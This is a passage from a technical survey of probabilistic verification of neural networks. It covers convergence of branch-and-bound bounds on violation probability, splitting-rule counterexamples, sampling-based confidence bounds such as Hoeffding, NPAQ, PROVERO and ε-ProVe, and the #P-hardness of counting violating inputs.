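Let R_t be the union of the undecided boxes after round t. The interval's width is P(R_t). Each round only decides boxes or splits them, so R_t contains R_{t+1}, and the width tends to P(R), where R is the set of inputs that are never decided.

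Now assume a strong form of the splitting condition: for every input x outside a set of probability zero, either the algorithm decides a box containing x, or the undecided boxes containing x shrink to x.

Take such an input with g(x) ≠ 0, say g(x) = 0.1, and suppose its boxes shrink to x. The bounds on each box enclose 0.1, and the gap between them tends to zero. Once the gap is below 0.1, the lower bound is positive and the algorithm labels the box safe. The same argument applies when g(x) is negative. So apart from a set of probability zero, R contains only inputs with g(x) = 0, and by the boundary condition these also have probability zero. Hence P(R) = 0 and the width tends to zero. Since p lies in every interval, both ends converge to p.

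### The printed splitting condition is too weak

In the preprint, a splitting rule is *dimension-alternating* if, for any box and any input whose range has positive width, repeated splitting eventually produces some box with a narrower range for that input. This definition doesn't imply the convergence proof's claim that *all* undecided boxes shrink to points, because a rule can satisfy it while narrowing that input's range in only a few boxes.

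Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the network returns x₂, and values below 0.5 are violations. Then g = x₂ − 0.5 and p = 0.5. Consider the following splitting rule:

1. Cut the square along x₁ into four vertical strips and reserve one of them.
2. Cut each of the other three strips along x₁ into eight and reserve one of the eight.
3. Continue with sixteen, thirty-two and so on.
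4. Inside reserved strips, always cut the longest side. Everywhere else, cut only along x₁.

Every box outside the reserved strips will later contain a reserved strip, where the rule does cut x₂. The printed definition is therefore satisfied. But the total width of the unreserved strips tends to

3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.578.

These strips always run the full height of the square, so g takes both signs on each one and no valid bound can decide it. The interval never becomes narrower than 0.578, even though the bounds, the selection and the boundary all meet their conditions.

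The printed proof wrongly assumes that the safe inputs left over at the end would include a whole box if they had positive volume. In the example, the leftover values of x₁ have total length 0.578 but contain no interval, so no box fits inside.

The theorem does hold under the strong condition, and cutting the longest side of every box satisfies that condition. With n inputs, at most n such cuts halve the length of the longest side, because each cut halves a side that is still longer than half the original maximum. If some sides are unbounded, the rule cuts those first, and cutting at the doubling positions puts any given input into a bounded box after finitely many cuts. PV with longest-edge splitting therefore converges, as Boetius and colleagues claim.

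### The fastest splitting rule can stall

The rule that performed best in their experiments is a heuristic called BaBSB. For each input, it tries out a cut and computes quick interval-arithmetic bounds on g for the two halves. It gives the cut the score

max(higher of the two lower bounds, −lower of the two upper bounds)

and makes the cut with the highest score, which is the one that brings a half closest to a decision. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover this rule.

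The gap is real, because BaBSB can cut the same input forever. Let x₁ be uniform on [0, 1] and x₂ uniform on [−1, 1], and let

y = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) + 0.2 ReLU(x₁),

which equals |x₂| + 0.2x₁. Outputs below 0.5 are violations, so g = y − 0.5 and p = 0.4. Consider a box in which x₁ runs from a to b and x₂ still has its full range.

- Cutting x₂ at zero gives two halves with the same bounds on g, from 0.2a − 0.5 to 0.2b + 0.5. The score is 0.2a − 0.5.
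- Cutting x₁ at its midpoint m gives the upper half a lower bound of 0.2m − 0.5, which is the score.

Since m is greater than a, BaBSB cuts x₁. The same comparison applies to both halves, so BaBSB never cuts x₂. Every box then contains both safe and violating inputs, and the interval stays at [0, 1].

A variant called BaBSB-LongestEdge-k prevents this by cutting the longest side at every k-th level of splitting and using BaBSB at the other levels. BaBSB's cuts never lengthen a side, so at most kn cuts are needed to halve the longest one, and the convergence proof applies. In this example the longest side is x₂, so the variant cuts it at zero after at most k levels. The BaBSB levels then cut x₂ as well, because the halves no longer have the same bounds.

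Boetius and colleagues say the variant performs about as well as BaBSB, but their main experiments use plain BaBSB. The intervals they report in those experiments are still sound, although the completeness theorem doesn't apply.

### Regions where g is exactly zero

The boundary condition guards against networks on which the bounds never settle the sign of g. A network with two identical neurons and opposite output weights is enough:

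y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where y < 0 is a violation.

Here g = y = 0 for every x, so there are no violations and p = 0. Let x be standard normal. After the cut at zero, both neurons return 0 on the negative half, so interval arithmetic labels it safe. On a box [a, b] with 0 ≤ a < b, each neuron has the range [a, b]. Interval arithmetic does not track that the neurons are equal, so it bounds their difference by [a − b, b − a]. This range contains negative numbers however small the box is, so the positive half-line stays undecided and the violation interval stays at [0, 0.5].

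CROWN needs no further cuts after the one at zero. On the positive half, both neurons are active and CROWN keeps their outputs as linear functions of the input, so it computes x − x = 0 and proves that half safe. The interval becomes [0, 0], even though g is zero everywhere. The boundary condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

Even interval arithmetic can converge without it. If the limit on y in the running example were 0 instead of 0.5, g would be zero on the whole middle piece, which has probability 0.8186. Both ReLUs are inactive there, so interval arithmetic returns exactly zero and labels the piece safe.

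For ReLU networks, CROWN doesn't need the condition in exact arithmetic if it also computes the bounds on the hidden neurons. Around almost every input there is a small box on which no ReLU switches. On that box, CROWN computes the network's exact affine formula, so its lower bound on g is zero if g is zero on the whole box.

Boetius and colleagues consider the condition mild because the analyst can replace g ≥ 0 with g ≥ ε for a small ε > 0. At most countably many values of ε have P(g = ε) > 0, so a suitable one always exists. But in the network with two identical neurons, this replacement makes every input a violation and changes p from 0 to 1, whereas relaxing the requirement to g ≥ −ε would leave p at 0. In general, as ε shrinks, P(g < −ε) rises to p, while P(g < ε) falls to P(g ≤ 0), which exceeds p exactly when the boundary has positive probability. The analyst can therefore use the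 relaxed requirement to bound p from below and the stricter one to bound it from above, although the upper bound may be loose.

The preprint's encoding of demographic parity violates the boundary condition. It uses an input x_a that is 1 for members of the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and writes "this person is disadvantaged" as −x_a ≥ 0. The left side is zero for every disadvantaged person, so the boundary has the same probability as the whole disadvantaged group. PV handles this because a cut along x_a fixes its value and makes the bound exact. Tightening the requirement to −x_a ≥ ε would make the event impossible. Writing 0.5 − x_a ≥ 0 describes the same people and keeps the function away from zero.

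### Ties

PV bounds all the probabilities in a condition in parallel and returns an answer as soon as the resulting bounds on f determine whether f is at least 0.

For demographic parity with a threshold of 0.8,

f = (p₁p₄)/(p₂p₃) − 0.8,

where p₁ is the probability that a person is disadvantaged and accepted, p₂ that the person is disadvantaged, p₃ that the person is advantaged and accepted, and p₄ that the person is advantaged. The ratio must be well defined, so p₂ and p₃ cannot be zero.

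Suppose each group makes up half the population and the network accepts 50% of advantaged people. For simplicity, suppose also that PV computes p₂ and p₄ exactly. The table gives the resulting bounds on the ratio when PV computes p₁ and p₃ to within ±0.01 or ±0.001.

| Disadvantaged people accepted | True ratio | Bounds with error 0.01 | Bounds with error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.84 | [0.769, 0.917] | [0.833, 0.847] |
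| 40% | 0.80 | [0.731, 0.875] | [0.793, 0.807] |

At 42%, PV can return "satisfied" once the error falls to about 0.0055. At 40%, the network meets the criterion exactly, but the bounds include ratios below 0.8 as long as any error remains, so PV keeps narrowing them without ever returning an answer.

Raising the threshold to 0.801 would let PV finish, but it would answer "violated", which is wrong for the original threshold. It would be more informative to stop at a chosen precision and report that the ratio is within, say, 0.001 of the threshold.

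PV can handle ties if every input is discrete and has finitely many values. Repeated cuts then reduce every undecided box to a single point, where the bounds coincide and determine the sign of g. PV obtains the exact probabilities after finitely many rounds and, in exact arithmetic, can confirm that f is zero. It also doesn't need the boundary condition in this case.

### Other ways to choose the regions

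The fairness verifier FairSquare also adds up the probabilities of boxes, and PV's strategy of working on the most probable boxes first comes from FairSquare. FairSquare refines its boxes with an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a formula combining logic and arithmetic or proves that none exist. Boetius and colleagues replaced this computationally intensive search with simple cuts and bound propagation. FairSquare also relies on converging bounds, so it has the same difficulty with ties.

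ProVe_SLR is a branch-and-bound verifier for uniformly distributed inputs. Boetius and colleagues write that it computes a probability exactly instead of refining bounds. Boxes generally can't do this for continuous inputs, because finitely many boxes can't completely fill a violating region with a slanted boundary, just as finitely many rectangles can't fill a triangle. An exact answer from boxes therefore has to refer to a finite set of inputs, such as a grid of rounded values.

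Wang and Tsiotras avoid the limiting process by splitting on neurons instead of inputs. Each split fixes whether one ReLU is active. After finitely many splits, every ReLU in a subproblem is fixed, so the network is affine there and needs no relaxation. This requires no condition on the boundary or on how fast boxes shrink, but the method has to integrate over polytopes instead of boxes.

### Cuts guided by samples

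Li and colleagues still use boxes but try to place the cuts near the boundary of the violation set. Their algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability and processes it as follows.

1. It draws sample points in the box, half from the input distribution and half uniformly. The uniform half makes sure that the margins of the box are represented.
2. If the sample contains both safe and violating points, it draws further points and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. The chance of keeping a point falls exponentially with its rank when the points are sorted by that distance.
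3. It fits a regression tree to the points. Such a tree predicts a value by cutting the space repeatedly along single inputs.
4. It applies CROWN to each box at the ends of the tree and labels it safe, violating or undecided.

The tree chooses each cut to minimize

(variance on the left × number of points on the left + the same product for the right) / L^α,

where L measures how widely the points are spread along the input being cut, and the user chooses α. The numerator is small if the points on each side have similar values. Dividing by L^α favours cuts along inputs on which the points are widely spread, which discourages thin boxes.

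CROWN assigns the labels, so the intervals are sound. Li and colleagues also claim that the algorithm always terminates with an interval narrower than the tolerance ε. They argue that repeated refinement drives the undecided volume to zero, and they refer to the termination proof for ordinary branch and bound. But they state no condition on the set where g = 0, and without one the claim is false for some networks their method accepts.

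Suppose a network with two tanh neurons computes y = tanh(x) − tanh(x), and y ≥ 0 is safe. Every input is safe and g is zero everywhere. CROWN encloses each neuron between two straight lines, and it bounds y from below by subtracting the upper line of one neuron from the lower line of the other. Because tanh is curved, there is a gap between the lines on every box of positive width, so the lower bound is always negative. The loop therefore never decides a box and never stops. CROWN would handle the same network with ReLUs, but Li and colleagues present support for other activation functions as an advantage of their method over ProbStar.

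The claim also requires cuts that make undecided boxes shrink toward zero width in every direction, which the formula does not guarantee. For example, a rule that removed a quarter of a box's width, then an eighth of what was left, then a sixteenth, and so on, could refine the box forever without reducing it to a point. Cutting the longest side in half at every k-th level would ensure that the boxes shrink as required, as it does for BaBSB.

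The inputs outside the initial box are a smaller problem. Because they stay undecided, the width of the interval tends to their total probability instead of zero. The interval would have the promised width if the initial box left out a probability of less than ε/2 and the algorithm stopped when the undecided boxes held less than ε/2. PV avoids the problem because its unbounded boxes count as undecided until bound propagation decides them.

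### Abstraction refinement for neural policies

Tightening bounds on a probability from both sides also works for systems that act over many steps. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, consider a neural network that chooses an action in each state. The state determines the network's choice, but the action's outcome is random. In one benchmark, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The paper bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the worst permitted starting state. If the rules allow several transitions for the same action, the analysis also uses the worst one.

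The method groups states instead of cutting boxes. It puts two states in the same group if they satisfy the same *predicates* from a list of linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. One group can lead to another if the network's action in at least one state of the first group can lead to a state in the second. This grouped system allows everything the real system can do and usually more, so its highest probability of reaching an unsafe group is an upper bound on the true probability.

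The algorithm starts with one predicate, which defines the unsafe states. To check whether the unsafety probability is at most a limit p_u, it repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the highest unsafety probability in the grouped system. If it is at most p_u, answer "safe".
2. Otherwise, collect the most probable unsafe paths through the groups until their total probability exceeds p_u.
3. Check whether the real system, with the network choosing the actions, can follow all these paths from one common starting state. If it can, answer "unsafe".
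4. If it can't, add predicates that separate the states responsible for the false alarm, and start again.

A false alarm can arise because the environment does not allow one of the paths, or because the network chooses a different action somewhere along it. It can also arise when each path is possible but only from a different starting state, so their probabilities should not be added. The check for a common starting state can reject a real violation and cause an unnecessary refinement, but it never produces a false "unsafe".

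Vinzent and colleagues prove that the answers are correct and that the algorithm terminates. Their termination proof is simpler than the one for PV and needs neither bounds that tighten in the limit nor a condition on a boundary. Every state variable is a bounded integer, so there are finitely many states. Each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, which can happen only finitely often before the grouped system matches the real one exactly. The algorithm also terminates when the exact probability equals p_u, because that value passes the test in step 1.

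A second version of the algorithm adjusts p_u in steps of 0.05 and returns an interval for the worst-case unsafety probability. Vinzent and colleagues tested it on 32 combinations of planning task and neural policy, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each. The algorithm reached the requested precision on 16. Ten of these policies were almost certain to fail, with lower bounds of 0.95 or more, and the other six had intervals such as [0.17, 0.19] and [0.37, 0.41]. On ten of the 16 unfinished cases, the interval was still [0.1, 1] when the run ended. Those intervals are sound but give little information about the policy, even though the theorem guarantees an answer given enough time and memory.

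## Sampling: bounds that hold with a stated confidence

An interval that is certain to contain the true probability can stay very wide if the network has many inputs or the verifier runs out of time. Sampling avoids the search for regions. The verifier draws inputs at random from the distribution P, runs the network on each and counts the violations. It needs only the network's outputs, and the number of samples doesn't depend on how many neurons or inputs the network has. However, the resulting interval may not contain the true probability.

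### What the confidence level refers to

An interval computed from samples is random, because a different sample would give a different interval. A sampling method is therefore only probably sound. For every network and every value of p, it guarantees

P(L ≤ p ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random samples. The violation probability p itself is fixed. Once the verifier has reported [0.06, 0.08], this interval either contains p or doesn't, and δ limits how often the procedure produces an interval that doesn't.

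Both p and δ are probabilities of error, but p is the probability that the network fails on an input, while δ is the probability that the verifier reports a false bound on p. If a verifier reports that p is at most 0.0007 with 99.9% confidence, the network may still fail on 7 inputs in 10,000 when the report is correct. Here δ is 0.1%, the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false report. Drawing more samples can reduce δ, but it doesn't change p.

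### Two bounds

The simplest bound applies when the sample contains no violations. If the violation probability is p, then n independent samples are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Choose U so that (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, which gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If p is greater than U, a sample without violations has a probability below δ, so the verifier wrongly reports "p ≤ U" with probability less than δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, U is 0.00069. If the sample contains one violation, the verifier solves (1 − U)ⁿ + nU(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹ = δ, and the bound rises to 0.00092.

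For small U, the bound from a sample with no violations is close to ln(1/δ)/n, or 6.9/n at 99.9% confidence. Proving that violations are rare therefore requires very large samples. In the version of the running example where y may go up to 4, p is about 3 in ten million. To prove at this confidence that p is at most one in a million, the verifier needs 6.9 million samples without a violation. A sample of that size contains about two violations on average, so the attempt fails about 86% of the time even though the claim is true.

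Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided bound for any number of violations. Let X be the number of violations in n samples. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(X − np ≥ nt) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(s(X − np))] ≤ e^(−snt + ns²/8).

The last step holds because each sample contributes a factor of at most e^(s²/8) to the expected value. Choosing s = 4t makes the right side as small as possible, e^(−2nt²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so

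P(|X/n − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For an error of t = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this requires n ≥ ln(2,000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 samples. In the running example, a sample of this size contains about 2,775 violations, and a typical interval is [0.063, 0.083]. Making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many samples. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra samples, since reducing δ from 0.001 to one in a billion raises n only to about 107,000.

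Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice when violations are rare. With no violations in 10,000 samples, its one-sided version gives p ≤ 0.0186, which is 27 times the bound above.

### Repeated looks at the data

These guarantees assume that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and computes one interval. Suppose the analyst wants to certify that p is at most 0.00069, but p is actually 0.0007. A sample of 10,000 contains no violations with probability 0.0009, so a single attempt rarely produces a false certificate. If the analyst discards every sample that contains a violation and tries again, up to 100 attempts in total, the probability of a false certificate rises to 0.087.

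Checking the interval repeatedly as the sample grows can also raise the error probability. As with separate confidence intervals for the pieces of a network, the error probabilities can add up, so an analyst who plans k looks should allow each one an error probability of δ/k. If the number of looks is not known in advance, look number j can use δ/(j(j + 1)), because these values add up to δ. On the tenth look, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 61,500 samples for an estimation error of 0.01, compared with 38,000 for a single look.

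### Approximate counting for binarized networks

Some methods use randomness without drawing random inputs. In a binarized network, the weights and the outputs of hidden neurons are all 1 or −1. If the inputs are also bits, a logical formula can describe the whole network. Under a uniform distribution over d input bits, the probability p of a violation is the number of violating inputs divided by 2^d.

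Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, present NPAQ, a tool that estimates this number. The user supplies one or more binarized networks, a property, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. NPAQ returns a count r. If N is the true count, the theorem guarantees

P(N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N) ≥ 1 − δ.

NPAQ uses random hash functions to divide the solutions of the formula into small buckets of roughly equal size. A SAT solver, which searches for truth values that satisfy a formula, lists the solutions in one bucket, and NPAQ multiplies that count by the number of buckets. For example, 50 solutions in one of 2²⁰ buckets give an estimate of about 52 million. Because the solver searches for violations, the relative error stays bounded even when violations are extremely rare. In one application with 2⁹⁶ possible inputs,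 ordinary sampling would almost never find a violation if only a million existed.

The formula also contains auxiliary variables, which could distort the count. In one of the paper's examples, the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 on two bits has one solution, but its encoding has two because one auxiliary variable can take either value. To avoid this double counting, NPAQ counts only distinct assignments to the original variables.

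With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. These settings guarantee, with probability at least 80%, a count within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The actual errors may have been much smaller, because reducing ε to 0.1 for three fairness formulas changed the counts by at most about 10%, although it took about 16 times as long.

The guarantee is too weak for some of the paper's comparisons. In one experiment, 11 of 16 networks had more adversarial inputs (slightly altered images that the network misclassifies) after training meant to reduce them. Each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, so the order of two counts is guaranteed only if one is more than 3.24 times the other. The largest ratio among the 11 networks was 1.86. Exact counts would have been easy to obtain, because each image had only 5,051 variants with at most two changed pixels.

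NPAQ's results are now mainly of historical interest because its largest network had 51,410 parameters. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* extended approximate counting to ordinary networks in 2023.

### PROVERO: testing a threshold

The same research group soon moved to much larger networks by returning to random inputs. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, describe PROVERO, which tests whether p is at most a threshold θ. Its inputs are a black-box network, a distribution it can sample from, a property, the threshold, a margin η and a failure probability δ. It answers yes or no, and the theorem states two guarantees:

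- If p ≤ θ, PROVERO answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If p > θ + η, PROVERO answers no with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable. This margin avoids the problem of ties, which can keep branch and bound running forever. Because of the margin, a yes supports only the claim that p is at most θ + η. In one set of experiments, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a yes established a bound of 0.0011, eleven times the threshold.

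PROVERO saves samples by trying easy tests first. If p is far above the threshold, a small sample is enough to show it. If the early tests are inconclusive, the algorithm tests values closer to θ, which need larger samples. It divides δ by the maximum number of tests, about 19 for θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, to account for running several tests. In the paper's example with these values, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, while estimating p directly takes 55 million. However, a direct estimate using Hoeffding's inequality would need only about 9.2 million. Compared with that baseline, the paper's reported savings of 27-fold to 687-fold would be about six times smaller.

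The proof also contains an error that affects the "no" answers. It uses a bound on how far an estimate can exceed p, but the printed formula is valid only when the excess is no larger than p. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the settings used for the largest networks, the first test in the printed algorithm draws about 16 samples and returns "no" if it finds a violation. If p is exactly 0.001, the correct answer is "yes", but the test returns "no" with probability 1.6%, which is above the stated limit of 1%. PROVERO can therefore reject an acceptable network too often. Its "yes" answers still hold with the stated confidence, because they depend on the bound for estimates below p, which is correct.

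PROVERO's main result was that it scaled to large networks. Baluta and colleagues tested it on 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units, and obtained a yes or no in more than 95% of cases. ERAN, a leading verifier at the time, timed out on all five of the largest networks. The comparison is now dated, and ERAN attempts the harder task of proving that no adversarial input exists, whereas PROVERO shows that such inputs are rare.

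### ε-ProVe: labelling regions by sampling

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ε-ProVe, which takes a network, a property, a box of permitted inputs, a sample size n and a minimum side length ε, and returns a list of boxes that it labels safe. Unlike a single number, the list shows an engineer where those regions are.

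The algorithm resembles branch and bound, but it labels boxes by sampling instead of bound propagation. It draws n uniform samples from a box. If all are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all are violations, it labels the box violating. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats until the boxes reach the minimum size.

The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. With probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of future outputs will be no smaller than the minimum of n sampled outputs. This is the same calculation as for a sample without violations, with R in place of 1 − p.

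The theorem assumes that the inputs lie in [0, 1]^d and that R > 1 − ε^d. Let m be at least as large as both the number of boxes labelled safe and the number labelled violating, and let k be the largest integer for which the true safe set can be divided into boxes with sides of at least kε. If n ≥ log_R(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)), then with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Safety.** Violations make up at most a share 1 − R of the volume of each box labelled safe.
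- **Coverage.** The boxes labelled safe have at least ((k − 2)/k)^d times the volume of the true safe set.

The theorem's value of m is too small, because it counts only the boxes that the algorithm returns. Suppose the algorithm tests thousands of boxes that each contain slightly too many violations, and one happens to produce a clean sample. The algorithm then returns a single box, wrongly labeled safe. So m should count every box tested, including those the algorithm later splits or abandons. This correction needs few extra samples, since at R = 0.995 doubling m adds only about 140 samples per box. The experiments used 3,500 samples per box, enough for about 41,600 tests at 99.9% confidence.

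A more serious limitation is that the guaranteed coverage can be zero. With five inputs and R = 0.995, as in the ACAS Xu experiments, the condition R > 1 − ε^d requires ε to be above 0.346. No box inside [0, 1]⁵ can then have sides of 3ε, so k is at most 2 and the guaranteed coverage is zero.

On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe labelled 97.47% of the input volume safe, using 2,462 boxes and 27 seconds. Since up to 0.5% of each box may violate the property, this proves only that p is at most 0.030. Marzari and colleagues also drew a million ordinary samples in 0.6 seconds and found that 99.25% were safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, p is then between 0.0055 and 0.0095 with the same confidence. Ordinary sampling is therefore much better for estimating p, while ε-ProVe is useful when the locations of the safe regions matter.

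On another network, ε-ProVe labelled the entire input box safe. Its 3,500 samples contained no violations but could not rule out rare ones, so Marzari and colleagues confirmed the result with VeriNet, a non-probabilistic verifier.

### Why black-box samples can't give a certain interval

Suppose a new interval is computed each time the sample size doubles, and the intervals' error probabilities add up to δ. Then the width of the intervals tends to zero, and with probability at least 1 − δ they all contain p. But no interval is certain to contain p, so the method is not convergent in the sense used for branch and bound.

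No finite number of black-box samples can provide that certainty when the input distribution is continuous. For any finite set of sampled inputs, there is a network that gives the same outputs on them but is safe except in tiny regions around the sampled violations, and another that gives the same outputs but violates the property except in tiny regions around the safe samples. These regions can have arbitrarily small total probability, so the observations are compatible with values of p arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, and the only closed interval certain to contain p is [0, 1].

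Under further assumptions, testing inputs can give bounds that are certain. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the verifier can test them all. If the analyst knows a limit on how quickly g can change, each sample also bounds g at nearby inputs. In the running example, g changes by at most 1 when x changes by 1. At x = 0, g is 0.5, so every input between −0.5 and 0.5 is safe. At x = 3, g is −1.5, so every input strictly between 1.5 and 4.5 is a violation. These two samples show that the probability of a violation is certain to lie in [0.0668, 0.6171]. The limit usually has to be computed from the network's weights, in which case the network is no longer a black box.

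### Certain or statistical guarantees

Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-stakes uses, including medicine, education, and autonomous driving and flight. Baluta and colleagues in effect argue that many applications only need the chance of failure to be small and controlled, and that verifiers offering certainty could not handle the largest networks they tested. PROVERO also works on networks that make random choices internally, which the exact and branch-and-bound methods above do not cover.

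*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but warns that they are difficult to combine with traditional verification when a system contains both AI and ordinary software. Error probabilities add up in such systems, so a safety argument that relies on 100 claims, each with δ = 0.001, could be wrong with a probability of up to 10%.

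Unlucky samples are a fairly minor problem for sampling, since δ can be reduced to one in a billion with less than three times as many samples. Rare violations are a bigger problem, because showing that p is at most one in a billion at 99.9% confidence takes 6.9 billion samples without a violation. Sampling is therefore well suited to large networks and moderate thresholds. For very low thresholds, methods whose bounds hold with certainty are better if the network is small enough for them to decide almost all of the input space.

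### Combining samples with proof

Recent methods use sampling and proof for different parts of the task. Li and colleagues use samples only to choose the cuts, so their intervals are certain. RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), also builds its boxes with decision trees, but it filters them using new samples, which gives a statistical guarantee on how pure the boxes are and how much of the target region they cover. New samples matter because the old ones shaped the boxes, so a box can look purer on them than it is.

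*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies a probabilistic approach to bound propagation. It also describes earlier methods that use samples and linear programming to propose linear bounds on activation functions such as GeLU, then certify the bounds with an SMT solver. The solver rejects any incorrect bound that results from a bad sample.

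A verifier can also sample only the inputs that a proof has left undecided. In the running example, the first round of branch and bound in the table narrowed the interval to [0.0241, 0.0896], leaving an undecided mass of 0.0655. About 38,000 samples from the undecided boxes estimate the share of violations there to within 0.01 at 99.9% confidence. Multiplying this error by 0.0655 gives an error of less than 0.0007 in p. Sampling the whole distribution would take almost 9 million samples for the same precision. The narrower interval from sampling may be wrong, but p still lies in [0.0241, 0.0896].

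## What exact and convergent answers cost

The running time of exact and convergent methods can grow exponentially with the number of network inputs, while the number of samples that sampling needs does not grow. Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm avoids this exponential growth for every network.

### Counting violating inputs

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Whether a network has a violating input is such a question, because running the network once checks a proposed input. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the corresponding problems of counting the solutions. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most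 researchers believe is false.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, where a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and a solution must make every clause true. The proof turns each formula into a network whose violating inputs correspond one to one with the formula's solutions.

A simplified version for inputs that are bits shows how this works. For the clause above, a neuron computes

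ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let y be the sum of these neurons over all clauses, and let y below 0.5 count as a violation. An input then violates the property exactly when it satisfies the formula. With n variables, N solutions and uniformly random bits, p = N/2ⁿ, so an algorithm that computes p exactly also counts the solutions.

A decision-complete verifier would be just as powerful. Each answer to "is p at most c?" can halve the range of possible counts, so n + 1 questions are enough to find N. Choosing c strictly between consecutive multiples of 1/2ⁿ ensures that p never equals c.

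Approximation can be hard too. Marzari and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a count within a constant factor of the true one. Such an algorithm would have to return zero exactly when the formula has no solution, which would solve 3-SAT. Sampling shows that estimating p to within 0.01 is much easier, because this precision doesn't require distinguishing p = 0 from p = 1/2ⁿ. These results don't rule out a fast method that gives intervals of moderate width that are certain to contain p. As Boetius and colleagues point out, #P-hardness doesn't determine which problems are solvable in practice.

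### From a grid to continuous inputs

The theorem is about counting inputs, so there must be finitely many of them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* assumes that the inputs lie on a grid, which can be as fine as the computer's number format allows, and argues that this is no limitation in practice. An exact count gives the exact violation rate on the grid, but this rate can differ from p when the inputs have a continuous distribution. In the running example, p is 1/3 if x is uniform on [−3, 3]. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 200 of the 601 points are violations, a rate of 0.3328.

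A small change to the 3-SAT network shows that continuous inputs don't make the problem easier. Let each x_i be uniform on [0, 1], and add a layer that computes

b_i = ReLU(M(x_i − ½) + ½) − ReLU(M(x_i − ½) − ½).

This is 0 or 1 except when x_i lies in a strip of width 1/M around ½. The rest of the network receives b_i as its bits. At least one of the n inputs falls in its strip with probability at most n/M, so p differs from N/2ⁿ by at most n/M. Choosing M = n·2ⁿ⁺² puts 2ⁿp within ¼ of N, so rounding 2ⁿp to the nearest integer gives N. Writing down M takes only slightly more than n bits, so the network stays small. Computing p exactly is therefore #P-hard for continuous inputs as well, and so is narrowing a convergent method's interval to a width below 1/2ⁿ⁺².

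### A single piece can be hard

A list of pieces doesn't remove the difficulty, because computing the volume of a polytope is also #P-hard. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1]ⁿ and the network computes y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, where the weights are positive integers. One ReLU that is always active can do this, so the network has a single piece. For a set S of inputs, let a(S) be the sum of their weights. The probability that y is at most b is

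(1/(n!·a₁⋯aₙ)) · Σ (−1)^|S| (b − a(S))ⁿ, summed over all S with a(S) ≤ b.

For two inputs with weights of 1 and b = 1.5, this gives (1.5² − 2 × 0.5²)/2 = 0.875, the area of a square with one corner cut off. With n inputs, the sum can have 2ⁿ terms.

A general shortcut is unlikely, because computing these volumes would also solve knapsack counting, the #P-complete problem of counting the sets of weights that add up to at most a chosen limit. As b moves between two consecutive integers, the same sets S contribute, so the volume is a polynomial in b of degree at most n. Computing the volume at n + 1 values of b in that range determines the polynomial, and its leading coefficient gives the number of contributing sets of even size minus the number of odd size. Adding the same large number to every weight separates the sets by size, so the sets of each size whose original weights add up to at most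 the limit can be counted. Adding these counts gives the answer to the knapsack problem.

The difficulty comes from a growing number of inputs. If that number is fixed, cutting a polytope into simplices takes polynomial time. For a network with five inputs, the number of pieces is therefore usually a bigger problem than computing the volume of any one of them.

### How the number of pieces grows

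Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a hyperplane in the input space. Let r(N, d) be the largest number of regions that N hyperplanes can create in d dimensions. The first N − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most r(N − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part divides one existing region in two. So

r(N, d) = r(N − 1, d) + r(N − 1, d − 1),

which gives r(N, d) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d), where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N hyperplanes. Two neurons with one input can create 1 + 2 = 3 regions, the number in the running example.

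The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and five inputs, so it can create up to

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

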